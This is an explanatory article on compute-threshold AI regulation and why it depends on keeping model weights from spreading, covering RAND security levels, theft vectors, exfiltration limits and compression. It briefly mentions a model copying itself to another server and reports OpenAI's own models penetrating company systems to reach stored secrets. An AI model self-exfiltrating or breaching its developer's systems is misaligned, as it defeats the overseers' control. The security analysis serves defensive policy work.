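# Training-compute rules for AI and their dependence on keeping model weights from spreading

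## Training compute, model weights and what the rules control

Training-compute rules regulate artificial intelligence models by the amount of calculation used to train them. The European Union and California have such rules in force, the United States had one between 2023 and 2025, and researchers have proposed stricter versions, up to an international ban on large training runs. Most of these rules and proposals focus on the computing clusters where developers train models and don't cover most of the hardware on which people later run them. But a finished model is a set of computer files, and anyone who gets a copy can run it on hardware the rules don't cover. The success of the rules therefore depends partly on keeping those files from spreading.

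### Weights, training and inference

The models at issue are neural networks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes such a model as a large set of numbers, the parameters, arranged in a particular structure, the architecture. The learned numbers are also called weights.

In outline, a language model's training starts with more or less random weights. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting skill is stored in the weights. To use it, a person needs the weights, a description of the architecture, fairly ordinary software and suitable chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of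 the top open models, which developers publish for download, at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive.

Running the finished model is called inference. The chips use the weights to process a user's text and produce an answer one token at a time, without changing the weights. A developer trains a given model once, but any number of copies can then run at the same time on different machines. Fine-tuning comes between training and inference. It is a further, usually much shorter round of training that changes how a finished model behaves, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions.

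### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators write it as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations is ten times 10^25. In the technical literature, it is usually given in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second.

One way to get the total is from the design of the model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses the standard approximation:

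operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out the correction. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1-405B, which is about that size.

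The other way is to count chips and hours. Heim and Koessler use the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a full year if they never idled, though in practice they do. Newer chips are several times faster, but a run on this scale still takes thousands of them.

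People disagree about what to count as training compute. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, the first and largest stage, arguing that fine-tuning usually added about 1% and that other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. A recital of the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The difference hardly mattered when legislators drafted the Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. It matters more now because developers put a good deal of computing into later stages, which Epoch AI finds that current rules often leave out.

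### Why regulators chose training

The fullest early statement of the case is Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Some of its market figures have aged, but later proposals still build on its reasoning, which starts from a physical fact. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, and people can copy information at almost no cost. Chips are objects. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make them governable:

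- Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in data centers that draw a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it.
- A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip.
- Anyone can count chips and look up their speed.
- Very few companies make them. One firm, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-center processors.

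The same paper grades both the inputs to training and the trained model that results. Compute gets a high mark for all four properties, while the trained model gets low marks for detectability and quantifiability. The low marks matter as much as the high ones, because the trained model is what a regulator would have to look for once training is over.

Another advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before a run begins, since large runs cost millions of dollars and companies plan them carefully. A regulator can therefore step in before the model exists, whereas testing a model's abilities requires a model to test. Heim and Koessler add that compute tracks spending. Under their assumptions, computing alone costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, so rules that start at those levels leave out universities and small firms.

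Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate what people do with AI, as they do with most products, but doubt that this would be enough for the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, and nobody can reliably find every copy. Some harms also spread well beyond the place where the model runs. If somebody uses a model to design a pathogen, the design can spread without the model.

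The case for counting operations is weakest where it links compute to danger. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but each of these links is loose, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Heim and Koessler accept this, calling training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and defending it only as a first filter for deciding which models a regulator should examine. They think tests of the model itself should then determine which precautions its developer must take. This modest claim supports some training rules much better than others.

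### Reporting, licensing and caps

The mildest kind of rule is a reporting threshold. A developer whose model's training compute exceeds a set amount must report certain information to the government or the public and take certain precautions. US Executive Order 14110 worked this way from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025. Its threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

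The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities". The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page keeps this presumption after the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it can designate models that fall below it. Providers of models above the threshold or designated by the Commission must evaluate them, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for a model to count as general-purpose at all. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

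California's law, SB 53, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to Rahman's summary, it requires transparency and incident reports, forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and sets penalties of up to $1 million. The threshold is high by 2026 standards. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Neither the EU nor California forbids developers to start a large training run.

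Licensing would forbid a training run unless the developer had permission. So far it exists mostly as proposals. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines legal licences with a worldwide chip registry, identity checks on buyers, and hardware changes that could shut down a cluster when it exceeds a set limit. The hardware changes are the most ambitious part, because they would prevent an illegal run rather than only let the state punish it. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that not all of these mechanisms are ready for use.

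The strictest kind is an outright cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction, and they want to halt progress toward it, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, in effect a licensing scheme below the cap, and smaller runs would need neither. Fine-tuning would have its own limit of 10^23 operations.

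To enforce the cap, the coalition would find existing AI chips through supply-chain records, intelligence work and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the monitoring. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, because these could let developers train more capable models while staying under the cap.

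The comparison below shows how the rules' compute thresholds relate to the training compute of a few well-known models. The model figures come from Rahman, who uses outside estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Operations | Rule or model |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring begin (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10^23 | Indicative line for a general-purpose model (EU) |
| 10^24 | Ban begins (Scher and colleagues) |
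| 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10^25 | Presumption of high impact capabilities (EU) |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B |
| 6.6 × 10^25 | GPT-5 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 |

A compute threshold has to be much more accurate as a cap than as a filter. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, the developer fills in some forms. A cap that is too low blocks a useful model, and one that is too high allows a dangerous model to be built. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, so they set the cap very low, below the training compute of several models that anyone could already download in 2025.

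### The hardware that runs models

A training-only regime licenses, caps or monitors large training runs but does not control the hardware on which finished models run. Its supporters deliberately leave that hardware out because they assume that nobody can control it or that nobody should. Their reasons vary with the type of hardware.

Some of the computing power that can run a model is too small in scale and too common to control. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. Sastry and colleagues think it neither feasible nor desirable to regulate every use of a model, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. Even the large installations have many owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably hold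 less than half of the world's AI computing power.

Other hardware might be sold freely because it is no good for training. When thousands of chips train one model, they must constantly exchange corrections to the weights, which requires very fast connections. Sending finished text to users needs very little bandwidth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests that a group of 128 chips could have fast links among themselves but a link to the outside so slow that they could answer users but not join a larger training run. It also recommends early work on chips that can only do inference. A regulator who worries only about training could see such equipment as safe to sell widely, even though it would still run any weights its owner loaded.

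The premise holds less well for the least powerful devices. Sastry and colleagues did not expect smartphone chips to run the most powerful models, though they noted that developers can often compress a large model to run on weaker hardware. The most important uncontrolled hardware is therefore probably small servers or small amounts of rented data center capacity.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the thresholds in the EU, the former US order and the emerging British framework all apply to training and not to inference. This is right about computing power, since none of the thresholds depends on how much is used to run a model. But the US order also required reports on very large computing clusters regardless of their use, so it covered some inference hardware too. California's law comes closer to covering only training, although its incident reports can concern models already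 in use.

The EU's AI Act explicitly regulates deployment. Its articles, reproduced with the latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cover the sale and use of AI systems and place duties on the organisations that use them, but exempt research and development before a model reaches the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts online access, downloads and even some internal use as reaching the market. These rules bind companies and public bodies as legal persons. They do not provide for registering or inspecting the machines, and they do not apply to systems that serve exclusively military or national-security purposes.

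Some proposals would regulate running AI as well as training it. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that an international agency oversee both, with hardware that reports its computation to the agency.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is the clearest example of a regime that leaves inference uncontrolled, although its monitored facilities would hold large inference clusters as well as training clusters because inspectors need to tell the two activities apart. Owners could keep running existing models there, and clusters below the 16-chip line would face no monitoring. Barnett, who works at the same institute, explains that the plan can allow this because existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues set the same condition, writing that governments would have to control inference too, and by more invasive means, once somebody has trained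 a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running.

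## Why controlling training depends on keeping weights contained

A rule that keeps a developer from training a powerful model does not keep that developer from running somebody else's. The argument for containing weights starts from this gap. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model has dangerous abilities only if somebody has put it through a large training run.
2. The regime controls large training runs.
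3. Anyone with a copy of the finished model can run it on hardware that the regime does not control.
4. The regime therefore limits who has the dangerous abilities only while no usable copy escapes from the developers and hosts authorised to hold it.

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists three ways a dangerous model's weights could escape its developer's computers: an attacker or insider steals them, the company publishes them, or the model copies itself to another server. The same argument applies to all three.

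How much containment matters depends on the type of rule. It matters most for licensing, which lets selected developers train dangerous models, expecting that nobody else will get them. A cap on training compute needs containment only if the limit turns out to be too high or somebody breaks it, because otherwise no dangerous model is trained. Escaped weights undermine a reporting threshold less, because its main purpose is to inform the government about what developers have trained.

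### Whether dangerous ability takes a large training run

Premise 1 can be true of an ability now and false a few years later, because better methods keep reducing the compute that the ability requires. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests of AI models on a single scale, estimates a factor of about 6. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and Scher and colleagues would ban training at 10^24. If an ability now requires 10^26 operations, a developer could reach it with 10^24 after about four years if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, two and a half years at a factor of 6, and little more than one year at a factor of 60.

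The sixtyfold figure is doubtful. It comes from a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. A reader there objected that the result depends on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. In the reader's view, the developers of those models had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with much less compute. The reader granted that such rapid catching up does happen. Catching up is what matters to a regulator here, since outsiders only need to match an existing ability. But a few unusual models are a weak basis for a general rate.

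If premise 1 fails, the regime fails even if every copy of the model is still contained. Containment is therefore useful only for a limited time. Suppose a developer keeps a model contained for three years while methods improve sixfold a year. An outsider who then starts from scratch needs less than a two-hundredth of the original compute. Containment has delayed that outsider by up to three years, and each further year of it is worth less.

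Two other techniques could weaken the premise. Barnett warns that letting a model work longer on each problem, as current reasoning models do, might make it dangerously capable without more training. Developers can also train a new model on an existing model's outputs, a method called distillation, to reproduce some of the original model's abilities without having its weights.

### Whether the regime controls large runs

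For premise 2, the concentration of hardware helps the regulator. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. An agreement between these two governments could therefore cover most of that computing power.

Barnett points out that tracking a large share of AI chips can still leave too many untracked. If there were five million chips in the world, a regime that tracked 99% of them would miss 50,000, which by Barnett's figures could be enough for a frontier training run. The missing chips could be smuggled, stockpiled by governments before an agreement took effect, or held at military sites that a government will not open to inspectors.

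A developer could also split a training run across many data centers. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100 chips spread over 20 data centers with 5,000 each. They argue that a state that wanted to break an agreement could afford this even if it made the run 30% more expensive. They expect such distributed training to become feasible and conclude that inspectors would have to monitor data centers much smaller than the largest ones.

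Even a secret training run takes thousands of chips, skilled staff and a long period of continuous work, all of which intelligence agencies might detect. Someone who obtains finished weights skips all of this. Barnett also judges that governments could recover from the subversion of their hardware monitoring, but that the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse.

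### The chips needed to train a model and to run it

Premise 3 rests largely on the claim that training a frontier model takes far more chips than running it. Barnett thinks training may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few can run the trained model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a hard test of this claim because of its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model when it came out.

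Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators (AI chips) because a large group of closely connected chips can serve users more cheaply. The minimum is much lower. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a popular program for running models, gives instructions for 8 of Nvidia's B300 chips or 8 of AMD's MI355X chips. With Nvidia's slightly older B200, the minimum is 16.

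The memory needed to hold the weights determines these minimums. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", which are separate blocks of weights, for each token, so it needs only modest computation. But the next token may need different experts, so the chips have to keep all of them in memory. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD, and barely fit on one server with eight B300s, according to vLLM.

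The table divides the sizes of several training clusters by 8 and by 64. The last two rows use clusters much smaller than Barnett's. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the model was trained on 2,048 chips, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train a Korean model, well short of the frontier, on 512 chips for about 70 days.

| Chips for training | Ratio if 8 chips run the model | Ratio if 64 chips run the model |
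|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (Barnett, high) | 12,500 | 1,563 |
| 10,000 (Barnett, low) | 1,250 | 156 |
| 2,048 (DeepSeek-V3) | 256 | 32 |
| 512 (A.X K2) | 64 | 8 |

With Barnett's figures, the argument holds by a wide margin even under Moonshot AI's recommendation, because training still takes at least 156 times as many chips as running. The ratio of 8 in the bottom corner is artificially low because it compares the cluster used to train one model with the chips needed to run another that has four times as many parameters. It also leaves out how long the chips are used. The training plan for A.X K2 comes to about 860,000 chip-hours, while running 64 chips for a day takes about 1,500.

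A high ratio makes running a model cheaper and easier to hide than training it. But Premise 3 requires only that the regime does not control the smaller cluster, and the European and Californian rules clearly do not control it.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is a less clear case. Its 16-chip limit for unmonitored clusters applies to memory as well as computing power, and 16 H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights alone are over a fifth larger than that, so a cluster that held the whole model in its chips' memory would have to be in a monitored facility. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster, which is more plausible for a one-terabyte model than for Kimi K3. Owners of small clusters might still be able to run Kimi K3 by compressing the weights further, or by keeping some of them in ordinary computer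 memory and accepting very slow answers.

Premise 3 would be false if a model became dangerous only when it ran on very many chips. Barnett acknowledges that this could happen with models that need a lot of inference for each task, but the clusters needed to run them might already be monitored. The philosopher Toby Ord has similarly objected that high inference costs make stolen weights less useful. But according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. On those figures, a given amount of computing power could run almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

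### The case against training a dangerous model at all

People who accept the three premises can still disagree about what governments should do. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a US regulator approve frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft. Developers could train very capable models but would need permission before training and again before release. The paper treats getting a model's weights as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

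Because of this equivalence, the regulator would have to verify the developer's security before training starts. Under the proposal, most safety tests take place after training, so the weights of a model not yet approved would be on the developer's computers during the tests and could be stolen.

Stealing a model's weights is not quite equivalent to training the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes the research organisation RAND as saying that weights could give an attacker full use of a model at a tiny fraction of the training cost "in some (though not all) cases". An attacker also needs suitable chips, and does not acquire the developer's staff or the computing power to train the next model. Stolen weights come close to replacing a training run for someone who wants what the model can already do, but they are a poor substitute for someone who wants to stay at the frontier.

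Scher and Thiergart find the same dependence when they consider how to monitor inference. Inspectors can monitor how people use a model only if they know about every running copy. They think the most promising way to ensure this is to keep the weights in a few monitored data centers from the start of training. Security would have to stop the developer as well as outsiders from taking the weights out, and rival governments would have to be able to check it. Scher and Thiergart want work on this kind of security to begin early because it could take many years to build, and they warn that it may offer the only chance to monitor inference. They also suggest that the United States might manage for a while with domestic law alone, for instance if strong export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights preserved its lead in AI.

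Barnett draws the strictest conclusion, that nobody should train a catastrophically dangerous model, however good the security. This category includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either.

Barnett's main reason is that no government could prove to another that a dangerous model was gone. A training run uses many machines and many copies of the weights, and developers save numerous intermediate versions. Tamper-proof records of all this might not be enough, because someone with access to the chips could try to recover the weights from physical traces such as power use. The developer could do this much more easily than an outsider. Rival governments would therefore have to keep watching the developer and monitor inference, even on small clusters. Barnett thinks preventing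 the training run would cost far less.

In practice, such a rule becomes a low compute cap, which also blocks harmless models. A government that wants near certainty might accept this, but one satisfied with good security and occasional inspections has much less reason to. Barnett concedes that the proposed measures are less useful to governments that accept lower assurance.

### Weights compared with fissile material

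Barnett's precedent for verifying an AI agreement is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The comparison works quite well for chips, which inspectors can count and locate, but badly for weights.

Fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, can be measured. Plant operators record how much they have, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. If a thief takes five kilograms, the stock is five kilograms short, although at a large plant small losses can be hard to tell from measurement errors. An exploding weapon uses up its material. A state can also reduce its stock of enriched uranium by diluting it while inspectors watch.

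A thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so counting the files afterwards won't reveal the theft. Running the model does not use up the weights, and anyone with a copy can make any number of further copies. Inspectors who watch a developer delete a file learn only that this particular copy is gone.

In this respect, weights are more like a bomb's design than its fissile material. A stolen design is of little use without that material, which governments guard closely. The equivalent of the material is the chips that run the model, and a training-only regime deliberately leaves those chips unrestricted.

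Model weights lose their relative value faster than plutonium, which remains usable for decades. A stolen model may fall behind the best models within a year or two, but it can still do whatever it could do on the day of the theft. Time therefore helps mainly if defenders use newer models to protect themselves.

### The odds that nothing escapes

Even good security can fail when several organisations have to maintain it for years. Suppose that five developers each hold a dangerous model, and that each has an independent 5% chance of an escape in any year. Over three years there are 15 chances for an escape, so the probability that nothing escapes is 0.95^15, or about 46%. The 5% is an assumption for illustration. RAND grades developers' security by how capable an attacker it can withstand, but those grades don't translate directly into yearly probabilities.

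| Holders over three years | Yearly risk for each | Chance that nothing escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 74% |
| 5 | 5% | 46% |
| 5, with two more joining each year | 5% | 34% |
| 10 | 5% | 21% |
| 5 | 1% | 86% |

For a 90% chance of no escape, each of the five developers would need to cut its yearly risk to about 0.7%. Reducing the number of holders also helps, which is an argument for granting few licences, but it leaves the most powerful models in very few hands.

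Failures may not be independent, because developers use much of the same hardware and software. Correlated failures can make an escape less likely. If each developer's risk stays at 5% but they always fail together, there is only one chance of an escape each year, and the probability of getting through three years without one rises to 86%. If two of the five percentage points come from a shared cause, the probability is about 59%.

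These better odds assume that the 5% estimate already includes the shared causes. A developer that examined only its own weaknesses might leave them out. If a flaw in common software adds a further 3% yearly chance that all five lose their weights, the original 46% chance of containment falls to 42%. Such a failure would also release five models instead of one.

Developers also differ in how secure they are. Suppose one has a 20% yearly risk of its weights escaping and the other four have 1.25% each, so the average is still 5%. The chance that no weights escape is then 44%. Perfect security at the four stronger developers would raise it only to 51%, while halving the risk at the weakest would raise it to 63%. A licensing authority would therefore do better to set a high minimum standard than to reward developers that are already the most careful.

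These sums leave out deliberate publication. Once one developer publishes a model with the dangerous ability, other developers' security can no longer keep it from spreading. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that highly capable models will probably be released openly if governments regulate AI only lightly.

### Which aims need containment

A government can decide who may use a model only if the model's weights are contained. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. It could do this because it controlled access to them. If the weights had been public, people with their own copies could have kept using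 the models.

The same episode gives other governments a reason to want weights to spread. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries cannot realistically train frontier models but can run models on their own hardware. They recommend that these countries use open-weight models in case they lose access to American or Chinese services.

Safeguards also depend on containment. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Someone who runs a private copy bypasses the filters, needs no account, and can try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* concludes that a leak of a model at ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models with dangerous abilities, would be disastrous unless the developer had a safeguard that no future fine-tuning method could defeat.

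Some strategies need only partial containment. Barnett and Scher describe a situation in which rival states keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep weights from terrorists and other private groups, but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Barnett and Scher doubt that this arrangement would be stable.

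Containment matters less for slowing the next training run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies a measure from the research group METR that is roughly the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. Both this measure and training compute have grown exponentially since 2019, and the paper derives a link between their growth rates. If that link holds, limits on compute would slow the improvement of later models even after an earlier model's weights had spread, because having those weights does not give anyone the chips to train a better model.

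Their model rules out the possibility that AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress no longer depends on more computing power. Barnett takes this possibility seriously, arguing that an AI model able to automate AI research could speed up algorithmic progress through inference alone. If such a model's weights escaped, whoever obtained them could use the model to find training methods that need less compute, and limits on compute would do less to slow the next model.

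## Theft of weights from a developer

Developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent theft, since a rival who copies the weights gets an expensive model for very little money. But security adopted for commercial reasons may not stop the attackers who matter most to a training-only regime, including the intelligence services of the states whose training the regime tries to limit.

### Attackers and security levels

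Most discussion of this problem uses a framework from RAND. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier developers. It listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- misusing passwords and other credentials
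- defeating the access-control system itself
- going around the main security system, for instance through a less protected copy
- exploiting weaknesses specific to AI models and software
- reaching data or networks that the developer has tried to isolate
- getting physical access to equipment
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or coercing people

Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 attack methods against real organisations. Good protection against one category of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, so a developer that guards its main servers perfectly can still lose the weights through a forgotten backup or a bribed employee.

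RAND also sorted attacks into five classes by the skill and resources behind them, and defined five corresponding security levels. A system at a given level should stop most attacks in the matching class and the classes below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic access control |
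| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, restricted software for using the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
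| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated storage, eight independent layers of defence |

The same state can be an SL4 or an SL5 attacker, depending on how much it wants the weights. RAND's fourth class covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, while the fifth covers the few to which it gives top priority. Rules that restrict only training could make stealing a model a higher priority, because a state that has agreed not to train a dangerous model, or cannot get the chips to do so, has few other ways to obtain one.

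In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". It did not think existing products and standard practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, yet developers earn their money by connecting models to the internet. SL5 would require new specialised hardware, redesigned data centers and probably help from national security agencies, and RAND expected some of this work to take years.

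The upper levels are also the least certain part of the framework. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on what it takes to stop states ranged from SL3 being enough against any attacker to no system ever seriously hindering a state's top-priority operations. The two highest levels are therefore a compromise between conflicting expert judgements, and a developer that met every requirement of SL4 could not be sure of stopping the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop.

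### Developers' security in 2026

Developers do not publish audited scores on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to rely on company commitments and a few general assessments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers commit to protecting weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have made no public commitment about security. Several of the safety frameworks it surveys tie security to a model's abilities. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company would halt work on a model with "critical" abilities until security met a matching standard. No standardised external audits show whether companies keep such promises.

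Anthropic has changed some of these commitments. An earlier version of its policy required strong protection of ASL-3 model weights against non-state attackers, but did not cover attackers in RAND's two highest classes. The company had also committed to pause if it could not implement the required protections in time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI explains that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind.

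Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates advice for the whole industry from the company's own roadmap, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the advice as naming security level 4 (SL4) and asking developers to guard against insiders, including the chief executive. He objects that a company should try to do at least what it thinks everybody should have to do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the two parts separate. In its roadmap, Anthropic puts security first among the areas where it must "quickly and dramatically improve". In April 2026, Anthropic said it had started its planned ambitious security research projects.

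In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale. Ladish had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. Developers have spent heavily on security since the talk, so his guess may now be too low, but there is still little public evidence that any of them has reached SL4.

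Attackers have improved too. RAND's feasibility scores date from 2024 and assume human attackers with the tools of that time. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues report in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that AI tools are speeding up the discovery of software flaws and shortening attacks. Some of these researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, which gives them an interest in stressing the danger, but recent events support the general point. In August 2026, International Business Times reported in *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* that OpenAI's own models had penetrated the company's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. A developer that doesn't strengthen its security can therefore drop a level as attackers get better.

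### Why the lack of known thefts is weak evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None seems to have become public in the year since. This is only weak evidence that thefts are rare, because a successful theft would probably stay secret.

A developer may not notice that its weights have been stolen, because copying leaves the original files in place. Gekker and colleagues find that there are no clear methods for detecting model theft or identifying the thief. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anybody discovers them. A developer that does notice a theft has reasons to keep quiet, and so does a government if naming the thief would reveal its intelligence sources.

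State operations in other fields suggest that a large share of any thefts of weights may never become public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish similarly says that most of the targets listed in leaked US National Security Agency records do not appear in any public account of a breach.

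A thief also has little reason to reveal a stolen model by selling access to it. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to compete with OpenAI on price. It makes more sense for the thief to use the model privately, which outsiders would not see.

If most thefts stay secret, the absence of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that somebody has already stolen a frontier model. If nine in ten thefts became public, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 4%. If only one in five became public, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. Both rates are made up for illustration, but the experts' accounts of state attacks point toward the lower one.

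### File size and limits on outgoing data

Weights are much larger than most things that hackers steal, which gives defenders some hope of catching a thief in the act, but size alone offers little protection on a fast connection. At 1 gigabit per second, a speed that many homes can buy, transferring one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours. Data centers have far faster connections.

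Large weight files are harder to steal when the defender limits how fast data can leave. At 1 megabit per second, copying out one terabyte takes about 93 days, which gives a security team far longer to notice. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits of this kind in SL4, since an attacker who has taken over the software could switch off a software limit.

Limiting outgoing data is difficult because a popular service has to send out a lot of it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. The total is some 3 terabytes a day, about the size of a large model. A limit just loose enough for this traffic could still let a thief copy a model out within days, so the defender must also check that the outgoing data consists of answers to users. RAND's experts argued heatedly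 about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from carrying out a copy, since a terabyte fits on a portable drive. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a major risk, so its requirements for SL3 already include reducing the number of people with access. Some experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

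### How much compression helps a thief

A thief can get around a data limit by making the files smaller. Developers routinely compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately. A thief can repair a damaged copy later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the files could become if the model could be repaired this way.

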